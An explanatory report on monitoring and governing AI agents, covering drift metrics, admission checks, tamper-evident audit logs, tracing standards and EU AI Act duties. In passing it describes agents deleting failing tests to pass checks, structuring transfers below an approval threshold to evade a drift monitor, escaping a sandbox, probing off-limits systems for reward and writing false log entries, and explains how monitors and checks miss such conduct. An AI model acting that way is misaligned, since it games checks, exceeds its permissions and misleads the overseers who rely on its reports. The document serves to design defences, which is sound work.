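In an invented example, an agent manages a company's files. At first, 70% of its tool calls read a file, 25% write one and 5% delete one. Over four weeks, these shares move in equal steps to 50%, 30% and 20%.

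| Week | Read | Write | Delete | Divergence from previous week | Divergence from week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | – | – |
| 1 | 65% | 26.25% | 8.75% | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 60% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 55% | 28.75% | 16.25% | 0.008 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.007 | 0.164 |

The last figure in the table is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.25} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.05} \approx -0.168 + 0.055 + 0.277 = 0.164.$$

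Most of it comes from deletions, whose share has quadrupled.

Suppose the operator sets an alarm at 0.02. The alarm never goes off with a rolling baseline, which compares each week with the one before, but it goes off in week 2 with a fixed baseline, which compares each week with week 0. The rolling figures even get smaller, because the same weekly rise of 3.75 points produces a smaller figure when deletions are already common. An operator who looked only at the rolling comparison might conclude that the agent was settling down.

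The weekly figures add up to only 0.037. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so measuring four steps in the same direction together gives a much larger figure than measuring each step separately and adding the results.

A fixed baseline goes out of date. If the company gives the agent a new job in week 5, the alarm will go off every week from then on, and people will learn to ignore it. A named person should therefore be responsible for deciding whether the new behaviour is acceptable and, if it is, recording a new baseline. This is a small re-approval, and an operator who resets the baseline after every alarm has in effect gone back to a rolling one. A rolling comparison is still useful for detecting sudden changes, such as those after a provider's update, and it costs little to run both.

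The baseline should also come from the behaviour that the organisation approved. Rath uses the first 20 interactions of each workflow. If an update arrived between the tests and the launch, those interactions already include the change, so the index won't register it as drift. Twenty interactions are also too few to capture rare actions reliably. If the file agent made one call per interaction, there would be a 36% chance that its baseline contained no deletions. The first deletion after that would make the divergence infinite, because the formula would divide by zero. Marín and Chaudhary avoid this by starting the count for every category slightly above zero, so an action the agent hasn't yet taken still has a small baseline share.

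### Harm, changed work and false alarms

A divergence of 0.164 could mean that the company asked the file agent to clear out expired documents, or that the agent is deleting contracts people still need. The tool shares could be the same in both cases, so somebody has to look at what the agent deleted to tell whether anything is wrong.

The formula also can't distinguish a change in the agent from a change in its work. An operator can test for this by giving the agent the same tasks every month on a copy of the data. If it handles them as before, the new shares probably reflect new work. Rath's index includes a similar metric, which compares answers to equivalent inputs at different times, but an operator may have few such inputs in ordinary use.

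Harm can also occur with almost no divergence. Marín and Chaudhary work through an example of fraud in which an agent attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account within 30 minutes. Each is below the $5,000 threshold for approval by a second person. Transfers are a normal part of this agent's work, and the monitor sorts calls by type, ignoring amount and destination. After four transfers, the divergence is therefore only about 0.002 bits, well below the alarm threshold of 0.085. A separate rule that adds up payments to the same account blocks the fifth. The example is calculated from assumed numbers, but it shows why the absence of a drift alarm is weak evidence that an agent is behaving well.

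The alarm can also go off when nothing has changed, because an agent's shares vary from week to week by chance, and they vary more when there are fewer calls. With three types of call and an accurately measured baseline, the probability that chance alone pushes the divergence above a threshold $t$ is roughly $e^{-nt}$, where $n$ is the number of calls. With a threshold of 0.02 and 200 calls a week, that is about 2%, or one false alarm a year. With 50 calls a week it is more than a third, which makes the alarm useless. A rolling baseline is noisier, because last week's shares also come from a small sample. With 200 calls in each week the probability rises to about 14%, so the rolling alarm in the example would probably go off now and then, but mostly because of chance rather than drift.

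Marín and Chaudhary set their threshold by simulation. They draw 5,000 random samples from the baseline shares, calculate each sample's divergence, and place the threshold so that only a chosen fraction exceed it. Either of the two data streams they monitor can raise the alarm, so they allow each stream half of the total false-alarm rate. The method assumes that calls are independent. Real calls tend to come in bursts, since a single clean-up task might involve thirty deletions, so the true false-alarm rate is likely to be higher. An operator with several months of logs can check the rate by running the alarm on old weeks in which nothing went wrong.

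### Why a check on each step can miss slow change

Kaptein and colleagues propose a system that checks every action before an agent takes it. A set of policies estimates the probability that the next step would break a rule, given what the agent has already done in that task. This catches some problems that a simple list of permissions can't. For example, a policy can allow an agent to read a confidential file and to send emails, but stop it from sending an email outside the company after it has read the file.

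Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that gradual change can still get past a check on each step. Suppose the system blocks any step with an estimated probability above 0.5. The agent's steps typically score 0.05 in its first month and 0.30 a year later. Every step passes, although the agent now works much closer to the limit than it did when the company approved it. Kaptein and colleagues suggest tracking the distribution of scores over many tasks. They note that this requires a baseline and a criterion for when a change matters, and leave both as open problems. The check on each step and the drift measure detect different problems, so an organisation with risky agents has reason to use both.

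### An alarm needs a response

Detecting drift doesn't stop it. Marín and Chaudhary argue that controlling an agent requires monitoring it, anticipating when it will cross a limit, and restricting it when it gets close. In their view, the Agent Stability Index provides only the monitoring. That is fair to the index but slightly unfair to Rath, who also proposes resetting unstable agents and sending work elsewhere. However, Rath's alarm rule doesn't specify who receives the alarm or what that person must do. OpenAI's staff had an alert on 27 June 2026, but the evaluation continued.

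To predict problems, Marín and Chaudhary fit a straight line to the last 50 values of their overall safety score and calculate when it will reach zero. Their worked example shows how an average can mislead here too. A loan agent gradually begins refusing applicants from one group more often than others. After 300 applications, the overall score is projected to reach zero in about 1,219 more, but the fairness limit alone would be breached in about 181. The gap arises because the other parts of the score are still high and raise the average. Marín and Chaudhary's system therefore also tracks the constraint closest to its limit.

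The system can intervene only by tightening a limit or stopping the agent, and a person must approve any loosening. This prevents an attacker from manipulating the system into loosening a limit, but after a run of false alarms the agent may be able to do very little until someone relaxes the limits. Marín and Chaudhary concede this, but they report no measured detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how often it would happen.

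### Whether drift grows or settles

Rath's simulated agents get worse at an increasing rate. The index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 after 300 interactions. Rath suggests this happens because an agent's output becomes part of its later input, so one needlessly long answer encourages the next. This feedback mechanism is plausible, but an experiment with real models found a different pattern.

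In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far three open models diverged from GPT-4.1 at each turn of a conversation. They compared the probabilities that the models assigned to possible next words, again using Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. In another, the model played a shop or airline customer with a fixed goal. The divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing. In the customer task, reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%. Another model's ratings of how well they stuck to their role rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

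Dongre and colleagues explain this with a restoring force. If $D_t$ is the divergence at turn $t$, they fit

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t.$$

A negative $b$ means that high values tend to fall, and the divergence should settle around $-a/b$. For the smallest Llama model, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, so the divergence should settle around 20.4.

The negative slope doesn't establish that a force pulls the divergence back, because random variation around a constant level could also produce one. An unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and $b$ would be near −1. Two of the three slopes measured without reminders are within 0.05 of −1. With reminders, the slope for the small Llama model was −2.44, and in this equation any slope below −2 makes the swings grow instead of die down. The estimated level for the larger Llama model rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7,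 although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. The results still support the simpler finding that the divergence did not climb during these conversations.

The conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns, so an agent that began to drift after 73 interactions would have looked stable throughout. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Rath, but it does undermine the assumption that drift must build up from the first turn. Without reminders, the models' role-playing was steady but mediocre, and part of their divergence from GPT-4.1 may be the permanent difference between two models. Other experiments with real models suggest that drift grows, at least within a session, since Chen found more violations after repeated compaction.

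Field data would help more than either study, but none of these papers follows a deployed agent over months. Hafez and colleagues come closest. They studied 58 conversations that one author had with commercial assistants during ordinary work, the longest of which had 1,402 exchanges. They measured how much each message helps to predict the next one, beyond what can be predicted from the previous message. When they swapped messages for others from the same conversation, most of this predictive value disappeared, so the measure responds to whether a reply belongs to its prompt. It also needs no labelled data. But Hafez and colleagues didn't test whether the value declined as conversations went on, or how often an alarm based on it would be wrong. They add that a conversation whose structure has changed may still produce acceptable answers.

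The clearest record from a deployed agent is probably the AMD director's analysis of Claude Code's decline in 2026. But Anthropic traced complaints from that period to changes in the harness, most of which would also have affected a new session. On present evidence, an operator has more reason to expect sudden changes from a provider than gradual drift in an unchanged agent.

An operator could test this on its own system by giving a fixed set of tasks to the long-running agent after 10, 100 and 1,000 interactions, and each time giving the same tasks to a fresh copy with the same model, instructions and tools. If both agents' results change, the cause is probably an update. If only the long-running agent's results change, something has accumulated in its history or memory, and a reset may fix it.

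## A proposal to keep rules and evidence attached to every action

A drift measure can detect a change in an agent's behaviour only after the agent has acted. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) proposes Constraint State Governance, in which software outside the model stores the rules, checks each important action against them before it runs, and logs the decision. Reinserting a rule after compaction keeps it in the model's input, but the model can still ignore it. Under this design, a forbidden action doesn't run even if the model has forgotten the rule, as long as the check is correct and the agent can't get around it.

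Li and colleagues intended the design for systems in which several agents share a task, though most of it would also work for a single agent. It is a blueprint, and they have tested parts of it only on recorded data.

### How a rule loses its force

On Li and colleagues' account, a rule has force when it meets four conditions:

- It is available at the point of action.
- It is tied to the authority the agent is using.
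- Somebody or something can check it against the action's real effect.
- An investigator can later reconstruct why the system allowed the action.

The purchasing agent's €1,000 limit has to be present when the agent places an order, and it has to bind any other agent that receives the task. The check has to use the total price, because an order for 40 items at €100 each would pass a check on the unit price. Afterwards, the records have to show which limit applied.

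A rule can fail in five places. In memory, a summary may turn "do not delete outside auth" into "clean up irrelevant files". In delegation, one agent's permission to read a file may become another's permission to edit it. In communication, a secret key may end up in a message between agents. In the audit record, a log may show that an agent deleted a file but not whether anyone authorised the deletion. In optimisation, an agent that gets credit for passing tests may delete the test that fails.

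Li and colleagues call all five "constraint drift". The term covers more than constraint gaps because it also includes a log without authorisations, which is an evidence gap.

### The rule record and the admission check

The system first turns each rule into a signed record:

$$\rho_k = \text{Sign}_G(k, H(c_k), \text{pred}_k, \text{scope}_k, \text{priority}_k, \text{ttl}_k, \nu_k).$$

Here $k$ is the rule's identifier and $c_k$ its text. $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The predicate $\text{pred}_k$ is a small program that tests whether an action obeys the rule. The record also gives the rule's scope, its priority over conflicting rules, its expiry time ($\text{ttl}_k$) and its version ($\nu_k$). $\text{Sign}_G$ is the governance software $G$'s digital signature, which an agent can't forge.

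At time $t$ the software combines the active rules with the agents' roles, their remaining budgets, the labels on sensitive data and a list of revoked permissions. This is the state $B_t$. Its digest is

$$D_t = H(B_t \,\|\, r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is a code that summarises the log so far and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text. Each agent receives a signed copy of the digest. To act, an agent submits the proposed action $a$, its copy of the digest, a permission $\kappa$ and some evidence $\pi$. The software works out what the action would read, write, delete or disclose, and then runs six checks. A check of this kind, made outside the model before an action runs, is an admission check.

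Li and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a user who asks for a login fix. The user forbids deleting tests, exposing keys, sending code outside the company and editing production settings. The agent that writes the fix may write only in `src/auth/`. Suppose it first edits `src/auth/login.py`, citing a failing login test as evidence, and then tries to delete `tests/test_auth.py`.

| Check | What the software asks | Edit | Deletion |
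|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Does the agent's digest match the current state? | Pass | Pass |
| Permission | Does this agent hold a valid permission that nobody has revoked? | Pass | Pass |
| Scope | Does the effect stay within the permission? | Pass | Fail |
| Information flow | May any sensitive content go where the action would send it? | Pass | Pass |
| Rules | Does the effect satisfy every active rule? | Pass | Fail |
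| Evidence | Does the evidence justify the action? | Pass | Fail |

A single failed check blocks an action. The freshness check stops an agent that missed a new rule, because the agent's old digest no longer matches. But the digest also includes $r_t$, which changes with every log entry, so if the check requires an exact match, agents working in parallel will keep making each other's copies out of date.

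### What each action leaves in the log

For every decision, including a refusal, the software writes an entry:

$$e_t = \text{Canon}(i, H(a), H(\kappa), H(\pi), D_t, \chi, \text{reason}, t).$$

$\text{Canon}$ puts the contents in a fixed format, so the same contents always give the same hash. The agent is $i$, and $\chi$ is 1 if the action was allowed and 0 if it was blocked. The edit leaves an entry with the agent's name, hashes of the edit, the permission and the failing test, the current digest, $\chi = 1$, a reason and the time. The attempted deletion leaves the same kind of entry with $\chi = 0$ and a reason such as "outside permitted folder; deletes a test". A reviewer can therefore see that the agent tried to remove the test, even though the file is still there and the final report may not mention the attempt.

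The software then updates the code that summarises the log:

$$r_{t+1} = H(r_t \,\|\, H(e_t)).$$

Here $r_t$ is the code before the new entry, called the audit root, $H(e_t)$ is the hash of the entry, and $r_{t+1}$ is the new root. Each root depends on the one before it. If somebody later changes the blocked deletion to an allowed one, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every root after it. The log is tamper-evident because anyone who kept a later root can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches.

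The entry contains hashes of the action, permission and evidence. This keeps private text out of the log, but the company has to store the originals separately, as it does when it hashes compacted text.

The order of steps is also a weakness. Li and colleagues write that the system records an event at the time of admission, but their algorithm runs an allowed action before it creates the entry. If the software crashed in between, the log would omit an action that had happened. Writing one entry before the action and another afterwards with its result would fix this.

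### Replaying 4,979 recorded tasks

Li and colleagues tested a reduced version, CSG Lite, on recordings from the privacy benchmark *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), which gave agents tasks involving invented medical, financial, legal and company data. A typical task came with 29 sensitive fields, of which the agents needed about three. A leak occurred when any other sensitive field appeared in the final output, in a message between agents or in their shared memory. In one case, an agent produced a harmless appointment confirmation but had already sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

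CSG Lite went through the recordings, removed forbidden content from each transfer and logged what it did. The table gives the share of the 4,979 recordings with at least one leak.

| Condition | Final output | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any of these | Log entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% | 0 |
| Filter on final output only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 1,556 |
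| Check on every transfer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% | 19,916 |

Filtering only the final output cut leaks in that output from 27.2% to 2.9% but left total exposure at 68.8%. Checking each transfer reduced total exposure to 5.7%. A company that reviewed only what its agents showed to users would have seen the drop to 2.9% and missed most of the remaining exposure.

The benchmark defines a leak strictly. Most of the exposure came from one agent passing another in the same system more data than it needed. This sharing matters under privacy laws that limit internal sharing, and it gives an attacker more places to look, but it doesn't mean that data reached outsiders in two-thirds of the tasks. Half of the benchmark's scenarios included an attack. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others of that age, so newer agents may leak at different rates.

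The replay tests only the information-flow and audit parts of the design. It doesn't test whether permissions stay narrow when agents delegate work, or whether an agent could get around the check. It also doesn't show how live agents would adapt, since the recorded agents had already finished. A live agent that received a message with half its contents missing might ask again, guess, or find another route.

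In a second experiment, Li and colleagues looked for filtering rules that remove forbidden content without removing too much else. A filter that was too strict reached zero forbidden exposure but kept none of the permitted information in the final output. The best one kept all of it, with forbidden exposure of 1.7% on recordings set aside for testing. But they counted permitted information only in the final output, so the score wouldn't have shown whether the filter had removed something an agent needed halfway through the task.

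They would eventually like to use such records in training. Any run that broke a rule would be excluded, however good its result, and the remaining runs would be compared on usefulness. A coding agent then couldn't earn a reward by deleting a failing test. OpenAI could have used something like this in the training run where some attempts to probe off-limits systems earned rewards. However, an agent trained against a fixed set of checks may learn to do what the checks don't detect. The replay can't show whether this would happen, because no agents were trained in it.

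### Vague rules, slow checks and hidden effects

Many rules are too vague for a program to test, and Li and colleagues give the example of "be careful with this data". They argue that a rule needs a testable form only when it decides whether a critical action may go ahead, and that people can handle the rest through written policy and review. This seems right, though it limits the design. Software could easily have enforced Yue's instruction to her email agent by refusing every deletion until she approved it. OpenAI's rule against flattery would have been harder to enforce, because no simple program can tell whether an answer flatters someone.

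Even a clear rule can lose part of its meaning when it is written as a predicate. A predicate that forbids deleting test files would still allow an agent to empty one or mark the test as skipped. The signature proves that the governance software issued the rule and its predicate together, but not that they mean the same thing, so somebody has to test each rule for loopholes before relying on it.

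Rules can also conflict, as when an auditor wants to keep information that a privacy rule requires the company to delete. Li and colleagues concede that people still have to set the priorities, but argue that their design makes the choice visible because the record shows which rule allowed the action. This is an advantage over an agent that settles the conflict by itself.

Checking every step could make agents too slow to be useful. The suggested remedy is to reserve full checks for actions such as deleting files, changing production settings, delegating authority or sending data outside, and to use lighter checks elsewhere. Li and colleagues report no measurements of delay, so the size of the slowdown is unknown. Experience with another kind of check is encouraging. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the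 computing overhead of its filters for model outputs from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what looked risky.

The hardest problem is predicting what an action will do. The effect of deleting `tests/test_auth.py` is clear from the command. If the agent instead runs a script called `cleanup`, the software has to work out what that script does, including any other scripts it calls. Li and colleagues accept that the check can miss side effects, and recommend treating an uncertain effect as a reason to repair the proposal, run it in a sandbox or ask a person. This could apply to much of a coding agent's ordinary work, because running a test suite also means running other people's code.

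A sandbox often solves this for files. The software can run the script on a copy of the project, compare the files before and after, and check the differences. It can't do the same for an email or a payment, because the important effect happens outside the company. But those actions usually include the recipient and, for a payment, the amount.

Li and colleagues claim a guarantee only under two idealised assumptions, that every critical action passes through the check and that every rule has a correct predicate. OpenAI's agents broke the first assumption when they got out of their sandbox. An admission check needs the same protection as any other security barrier. Li and colleagues say it doesn't replace sandboxes, limited permissions or human oversight.

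### What a hash chain cannot prove

An intact chain doesn't prove that every event is in the log. If an agent finds a way to delete a file without going through the check, the software writes no entry and the chain still verifies. To find such an action, someone has to compare the log with a record that the agent doesn't control. That could be the project's version history for the coding agent, or suppliers' invoices for the purchasing agent, where an invoice with no matching log entry means an order bypassed the log.

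The chain also does not prove that an entry is true. The software hashes whatever it receives, including false entries like those in the OpenAI agents' transcripts, so the entry should come from the program that carries out the command.

The protection also depends on who holds the roots. Anyone can compute a hash, so a company that keeps the only copy of the log can change an entry, recalculate every later root and present a chain that still verifies. Li and colleagues' guarantee applies only once the software has announced a root. If the software sends a root to an outsider every hour, the company can still rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected.

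The agent should have access to the log only through software that adds entries. The team that runs the agent needs to read the log but shouldn't be able to edit it, because it may contain evidence of the team's own mistakes. A separate security or audit department could hold the log, and a customer or outside auditor could hold the roots. A root is only a few dozen characters long, so storing it costs little, and it reveals nothing useful about the private text behind it.

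The evidence about an action may be split between companies, though. The deployer knows which instructions and permissions the agent had, while only the provider knows which servers and model configuration produced the answer. After Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, even a customer with perfect logs couldn't have told which of its answers came from the wrong servers. The deployer should at least save the identifier the provider attaches to each response, so the provider can look up the response later.

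### The fields an investigator needs

For an investigator to reconstruct an action, the record has to show which agent acted, which versions of the model and prompt it used, and what was in the model's context. It also has to show which version of the rules applied, what permission the agent used, who approved the action and what happened as a result.

Many companies will take their log format from existing tools. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does, and it has conventions for AI. The table compares the needed fields with Li and colleagues' log entry and with two OpenTelemetry documents, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. (A span is the record of one operation.)

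| Field | Li and colleagues' entry | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Yes | Yes, if available |
| Model and prompt version | No | Model name and agent version, if available |
| Context the model saw | Only a hash of the evidence | Off by default |
| Rule version | Yes, through the state digest | No field |
| Permission | Yes, as a hash | No field |
| Approver | Only if the permission or evidence names one | No field |
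| Result | Whether the action was allowed | Errors; other tool results are off by default |

Neither format is enough by itself. Li and colleagues' entry records why the system allowed an action but doesn't identify the model that proposed it. OpenTelemetry identifies the model better because it has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the one that answered. Facchini's 2025 audit failed to store which model answered.

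With OpenTelemetry's default settings, which also leave out the details of tool calls, a log could show that the purchasing agent called its ordering tool at 10:14 but not what it ordered. A company that keeps these settings may mistake a list of calls for an audit trail. OpenTelemetry gives sensible reasons for leaving out instructions, inputs and outputs, which are often large and may contain personal data. For production systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace.

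The conventions are also still changing. Wang (2026), writing for a company that sells such tools, reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release as of 21 August. A company can use them now but should record which version it uses, or a later change in field names may break its searches of older logs.

### The tracing gap between agents and tools

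Records are hardest to connect when an agent uses a tool on somebody else's server. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to tools and data. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe credits MCP's July 2026 release with better control over which agents may reach which systems, but criticises the protocol for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging.

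The criticism is mostly fair, though the July release did help with tracing. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the release fixed the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, a code that travels with a request from one system to the next. If every system passes the code on and records it, an investigator can follow a request from the user's program to the tool's server and beyond. The convention sets the format for systems that pass on an identifier, but Model Context Protocol doesn't present doing so as a duty. An identifier also only links records, so it doesn't help if one of the servers kept none.

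The same release began to retire MCP's own logging feature and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry for structured records. The logging feature will keep working for at least a year, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Moving to a common tool is reasonable, but an MCP connection then inherits the gaps in the table above, including the missing fields for permission and approver.

MCP also no longer has sessions at the protocol level, so a server can't use a session number to group one agent's calls, which makes the trace identifier more important. Each request now names the program that sent it and the program's version, but this doesn't show who authorised the call. Web requests must now also name the tool in a header, so a gateway between the agent and the server can log every tool call without opening the message. The agent can't edit that log if it has no access to the gateway.

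### The cost of keeping and reading logs

Srikumar and Nguyen warn that logging everything becomes impractical. They argue that for a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories, records of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost too much to store and process. They recommend less detailed logs, with closer monitoring for riskier uses.

The storage needed, at least, may be smaller than this suggests. Suppose an agent makes 50 model calls per task, and its input grows steadily to 40,000 tokens. At about four bytes per token, saving the full input of every call takes roughly 4 megabytes per task. But each input mostly repeats the previous one. If the software stores each new piece of text once and records which pieces went into each call, it needs only about 0.16 megabytes. For 10,000 tasks a day, that is 1.6 gigabytes instead of 40. The software must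 also store every summary that compaction produces.

Processing and reading the records can cost far more, as OpenAI found when it searched its old records for affected organisations. A company can reduce this cost by indexing a few fields, such as agent, tool, permission and result, and opening the full text only when investigating.

Srikumar and Nguyen also point to network security, where companies handle heavy traffic by recording only a sample, such as one packet in a thousand. This works for measuring traffic but not for explaining a particular action, which would have a 99.9% chance of being missing from the log. It is safer to record every payment, deletion, outside message and change of permission, and to sample only routine steps such as reading a public file. As the Medicare case suggests, the choice of what to record should depend on what an agent can reach as well as on its job.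 How long to keep the records is a separate and partly legal question.

### A reconstruction drill

The simplest way to find out whether a log is good enough is to test it before an incident. Someone picks a past action and tries to explain it from the records alone, without asking the people who built or supervised the agent. The action should come from a source outside the agent's log, such as a supplier's invoice, because a drill that starts from the log can't reveal actions the log missed.

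Suppose the invoice is for €1,400 of solvent that the purchasing agent ordered six weeks ago. The investigator tries to answer these questions:

1. Which agent placed the order, and which versions of the model, prompt and harness was it using?
2. Which quotes and instructions were in the model's input, and had compaction removed anything?
3. What was the spending limit at that moment, and did a check outside the model apply it?
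4. Which permission did the agent use, who approved the order, and what did that person see?
5. What did the agent send to the supplier, and what came back?
6. Does the log still match a root that somebody outside the team has kept?

An answer counts only if a record supports it. "The manager must have approved it, because the agent always asks" only describes how the system should work. If the log shows an approval but not what was on the manager's screen, nobody can tell whether the manager saw the price. The investigator should also write down how long each answer took to find, because a company that needs three weeks to find the model's input may be too late to stop a second bad order.

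Even a complete answer won't fully explain why the model chose that supplier. Running the same input again may give a different result, and the model's explanation of its choice can be wrong. The drill establishes what information the agent had, what it was allowed to do and what it did, which is usually enough to decide whether to fix the rule, the check or the approval process.

One successful drill is weak evidence that all of an agent's actions can be reconstructed. If a tenth of them can't be, ten random drills have about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and it takes 29 to reach 95%. A company can do better by choosing difficult cases, such as an action just after a model update, one late in a long session, one that passed through another company's server and one that the admission check blocked. Whoever runs the drill should have the authority to get missing fields added to the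 log, and should repeat the failed case once they have been added.

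## The EU AI Act's duties on logs, monitoring and responsibility

Most companies can still choose whether to keep records good enough for a reconstruction drill. In the European Union, the AI Act will make some of this record-keeping compulsory for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

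| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 25 | Deployer or other company | Take on the provider's duties after certain changes |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, suspend use if there is a risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use |
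| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents |

The postponement covers only the part of the Act that contains the first four of these articles. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment left the general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. Providers are therefore already formally required to monitor their systems and report incidents. But both duties concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet, so the duties probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

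Older systems get a longer exemption. If a provider first sells a recruitment system before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption suits a product with a fixed design, but an agent's behaviour can change a lot while its design stays the same. An older agent could start ranking applicants quite differently and remain exempt.

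### What the logs must show

Article 12, reproduced with its new dates on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations that may create a risk or lead to a "substantial modification" of the system, so they should help reveal drift. They must also support the monitoring that providers and deployers have to do.

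The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a recruitment agent might therefore argue that logging times and rankings is enough, but nobody could use that log to find out whether the agent's memory had changed the rankings.

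appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging every use of the model, partly so that the provider can detect drift. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are still insufficient when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, a log may show that a recruiter approved a shortlist, but not whether she had looked at anyone the agent left out. This is a persuasive account of what an investigator needs. Whether Article 12 legally requires it is less clear, since the article refers to events relevant to its stated purposes and doesn't mention how carefully people review results.

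Technical standards are supposed to settle such details. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes two draft standards that cover logging. prEN 18229-1 deals with logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970 specifies how a system should record events. In early 2026, prEN 18229-1 was still a working draft and had not reached public consultation. The standards bodies were aiming to finish the standards programme in the last quarter of 2026.

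The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were late. A company building an agent now can use the draft standards as a guide, but following them gives it no legal protection yet.

### Monitoring, suspension and incident reports

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and arrange competent human oversight. The Act requires overseers to have authority as well as training. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies rely on an organisational chart to prove this. They would do better to name the reviewer, state when that person should intervene, and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

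Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that a deployer must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A fault that only costs the company money doesn't trigger this duty. OpenAI's on-call staff apparently had no comparable rule when they found the agents' message board. But the Act places the duty on the company, so the company still has to decide which employee can switch the system off at weekends.

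Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, some of it from deployers, and to check that the systems still comply. The Commission had planned to impose a template for the monitoring plan, but under the 2026 amendment it will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. A provider that waits for the guidance will have little time to build a monitoring system.

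A serious incident under Article 73 is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* gives shorter limits of 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

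The 15 days run from awareness of the incident, so the provider can't extend them by continuing to investigate, but it may send an incomplete report first. However, Article 73 wouldn't have covered OpenAI's Medicare agent, and the reports it requires go to the authorities, not necessarily to whoever the system harmed.

However, the deadline does not limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. A provider that monitors poorly may never learn of an incident it should report, so the reporting duty in Article 73 depends heavily on the monitoring duty in Article 72.

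*Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on incident reports, but the Commission published only a draft that September. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that, under the draft, a provider may not alter the system during the investigation without informing the authorities if the change could affect later analysis of the incident. If an agent's memory caused the harm, the obvious repair is to clear the memory, but that also destroys the best evidence. The provider should suspend the agent, save a copy of the memory and tell the authority before clearing anything.

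### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another company takes on the provider's duties if it does one of three things:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A company could fall under the third case without realising it. A purchasing agent that ranks suppliers of laboratory equipment isn't normally high-risk. But if the company starts using it to choose between freelance technicians, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system, because Annex III covers recruitment and access to self-employment. The company would then have duties to assess the system's risks, document it and monitor it. It might not notice the change, because nobody has edited the agent and the manager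 who proposed the new use may not know about the Act.

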